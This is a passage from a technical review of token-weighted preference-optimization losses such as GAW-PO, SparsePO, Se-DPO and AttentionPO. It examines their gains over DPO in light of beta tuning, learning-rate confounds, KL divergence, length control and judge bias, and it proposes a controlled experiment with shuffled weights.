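Dutulescu and colleagues ran the most thorough sweep of β in their GAW-PO experiments, with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and about 209,000 preference pairs. GAW-PO lowers the weight of rejected tokens whose gradients agree with the chosen response. They used 11 tests with answers that a program can check, so no judge model is involved. At β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, against 41.34 for TIS-DPO and 41.02 for DPO. BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, account for about 0.7 of the 0.97-point lead over DPO. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO was 3.5 points behind.

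This comparison used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. In the sweep of β, both methods trained at 10⁻⁵. Dutulescu and colleagues say the two behaved similarly there at the larger values of β. The fivefold difference in learning rate could therefore account for most of the lead in the main comparison.

The methods' results differ more at smaller β. DPO peaked around β = 0.02 and then got worse, losing nearly all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, where it averaged 47.82, above DPO's best result in the sweep. This is the best evidence that a weighted loss can beat DPO even when DPO's β is tuned, because both methods were tested at the same seven values and DPO's best value was inside the range.

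But much of this gain comes from the smaller β rather than the choice of tokens. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by 5.8 points, about six times its lead over DPO at β = 0.1. At β = 0.002, even a control that gave every rejected token the same weight scored 3.7 points higher than GAW-PO at β = 0.1. On BBH, the lower β raised GAW-PO from 49.81 to 67.79, and the constant-weight control reached 64.96.

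The constant weight is still a sequence-level method, but it has two coefficients where DPO has one, since the chosen response keeps a weight of 1 while the rejected response counts for about half. A fair comparison with token weighting would tune both. Dutulescu and colleagues tried only one constant, the mean of their own weights, at one value of β. Tuning the constant as well might shrink gradient agreement's 2.1-point lead over this control.

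### Divergence and diversity

The benchmark tables for Se-DPO, AttentionPO, the frequency mask and GAW-PO don't show how far the policies moved from the reference model. The best evidence on this for weighted losses comes from Christopoulou and colleagues' 2024 SparsePO experiments.

On film reviews, SparsePO's frontier extended to larger KL divergence with little loss of reward. This is a kind of robustness, but a better frontier would need a higher reward at the same KL. Extra divergence is a drawback unless it improves quality or variety in ways the reward doesn't measure.

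The summaries of Reddit posts don't show such a benefit. At a sampling temperature of 1, SparsePO and TDPO produced summaries about as diverse and faithful as DPO's. The gaps were larger at low temperatures, but those gaps are weaker evidence of diversity because anyone who wants varied output can raise the temperature.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard 2, SparsePO averaged 6.65, compared with 5.74 for DPO and 7.22 for the supervised starting model. SparsePO therefore lost less than half as much as DPO, but it still scored below the starting model. Its 0.91-point gain over DPO could also be noise, because following about 17 more of IFEval's 541 prompts, a difference of less than two standard errors, would produce it with no change on the other five tests.

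### Tuning, length, repeats and judges

The four 2026 papers differ in how well they protect the comparison with DPO:

| Method | How DPO got its β | Length control | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se-DPO | Settings from the TGDPO paper | AlpacaEval 2, for the 8B model with ArmoRM | None reported |
| AttentionPO | Another group's trained checkpoint | AlpacaEval 2 only | Three evaluations of each checkpoint |
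| Frequency mask | Best of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | ± values without a definition |
| GAW-PO | 0.1 in the main table, seven values in a sweep | Not needed, since the tests have checkable answers | Three runs with different seeds |

AttentionPO had an advantage in tuning. Huang and colleagues searched four values of β for it and kept the best of several checkpoints from each run. For DPO and most other baselines, they downloaded models that the SimPO developers had trained after their own hyperparameter search. That search was probably careful, but it couldn't tune DPO for GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

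Length control helps less than it might seem. In the Se-DPO table, DPO and SimPO wrote answers of almost the same average length, yet the correction lowered DPO's score by 2.6 points and raised SimPO's by 4.2. This can happen because the correction uses length differences on individual prompts, but the size of the shift is a reason to look at both the corrected and uncorrected scores.

Most of the reported intervals don't capture randomness in training. Evaluating one checkpoint three times captures only randomness in sampling and judging. The ± values of about 0.7 points that Saini and colleagues give for AlpacaEval 2 probably leave out variation from the choice of prompts too, since they are smaller than the standard error from using about 800 prompts, which is around 1.8 points for a win rate near 50%. The spread across GAW-PO's three seeds may also come mainly from sampling answers, because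 the starting model, which had no preference training, has a standard deviation of 1.74 on GPQA, larger than DPO's 1.36.

The judge can also favor the same kinds of responses as the model that ranked the training pairs. Saini and colleagues ranked responses with ArmoRM and then reported the mean score from FsFairX, another reward model built on Llama 3, so a gain on that score is weaker evidence than a gain on the other benchmarks. For the fine-tuned Llama model in AttentionPO's tests, GPT-4 supplied the original ratings and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the results. Zhao and colleagues handled the ranking better by using two different rankers, and Se-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with both.

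### An experiment that would isolate the effect of token weights

To separate the choice of tokens from everything else that a weighted loss changes, an experiment would need four kinds of run:

- plain DPO
- DPO with a constant weight on each side of the pair, tuned like β
- the weighted method
- the weighted method with its weights shuffled among the tokens of each response.

Shuffled weights are a better control than random ones because they keep the same mean and spread. All four kinds of run should use the same learning rate, rule for picking a checkpoint and grid of β values. The grid should be wide enough that each method gets worse at both ends.

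Even if every method uses the same β, the shuffled run would train at a different effective strength from the start. In the Canberra pair, moving the weight of 3 from "Sydney" to the full stop raises the loss from 0.568 to 0.658 without any change in the policy, and the factor that scales the update grows by 11%.

Comparing quality at matched KL avoids this problem. Suppose DPO wins 60% of comparisons at β = 0.1 with a KL of 4 from the reference model, and 66% at β = 0.05 with a KL of 8. A weighted method at β = 0.1 wins 65% with a KL of 8. The weighted method is one point worse than DPO at the same KL, although it is five points better at the same β. Each policy's KL should be averaged over text it generates, not over responses from the dataset.

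A well-funded group could manage this experiment. Dutulescu and colleagues report 40 GPU-hours for one training run, so testing seven values of β for four kinds of run would take 1,120 GPU-hours, or 3,360 with three seeds. Tuning the constant weights separately from β would take more. The evaluation should include both judged conversation and mathematics and code tests with checkable answers, since Se-DPO's MT-Bench result shows that scores on the two can move in opposite directions.

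If the weighted method beat its shuffled copy at the same KL, its weights would be identifying tokens that matter. If the two performed equally well and both beat constant weights, uneven weighting would help for some other reason, perhaps by concentrating each update on fewer tokens. If constant weights matched both, two sequence-level coefficients would work as well as token weights.
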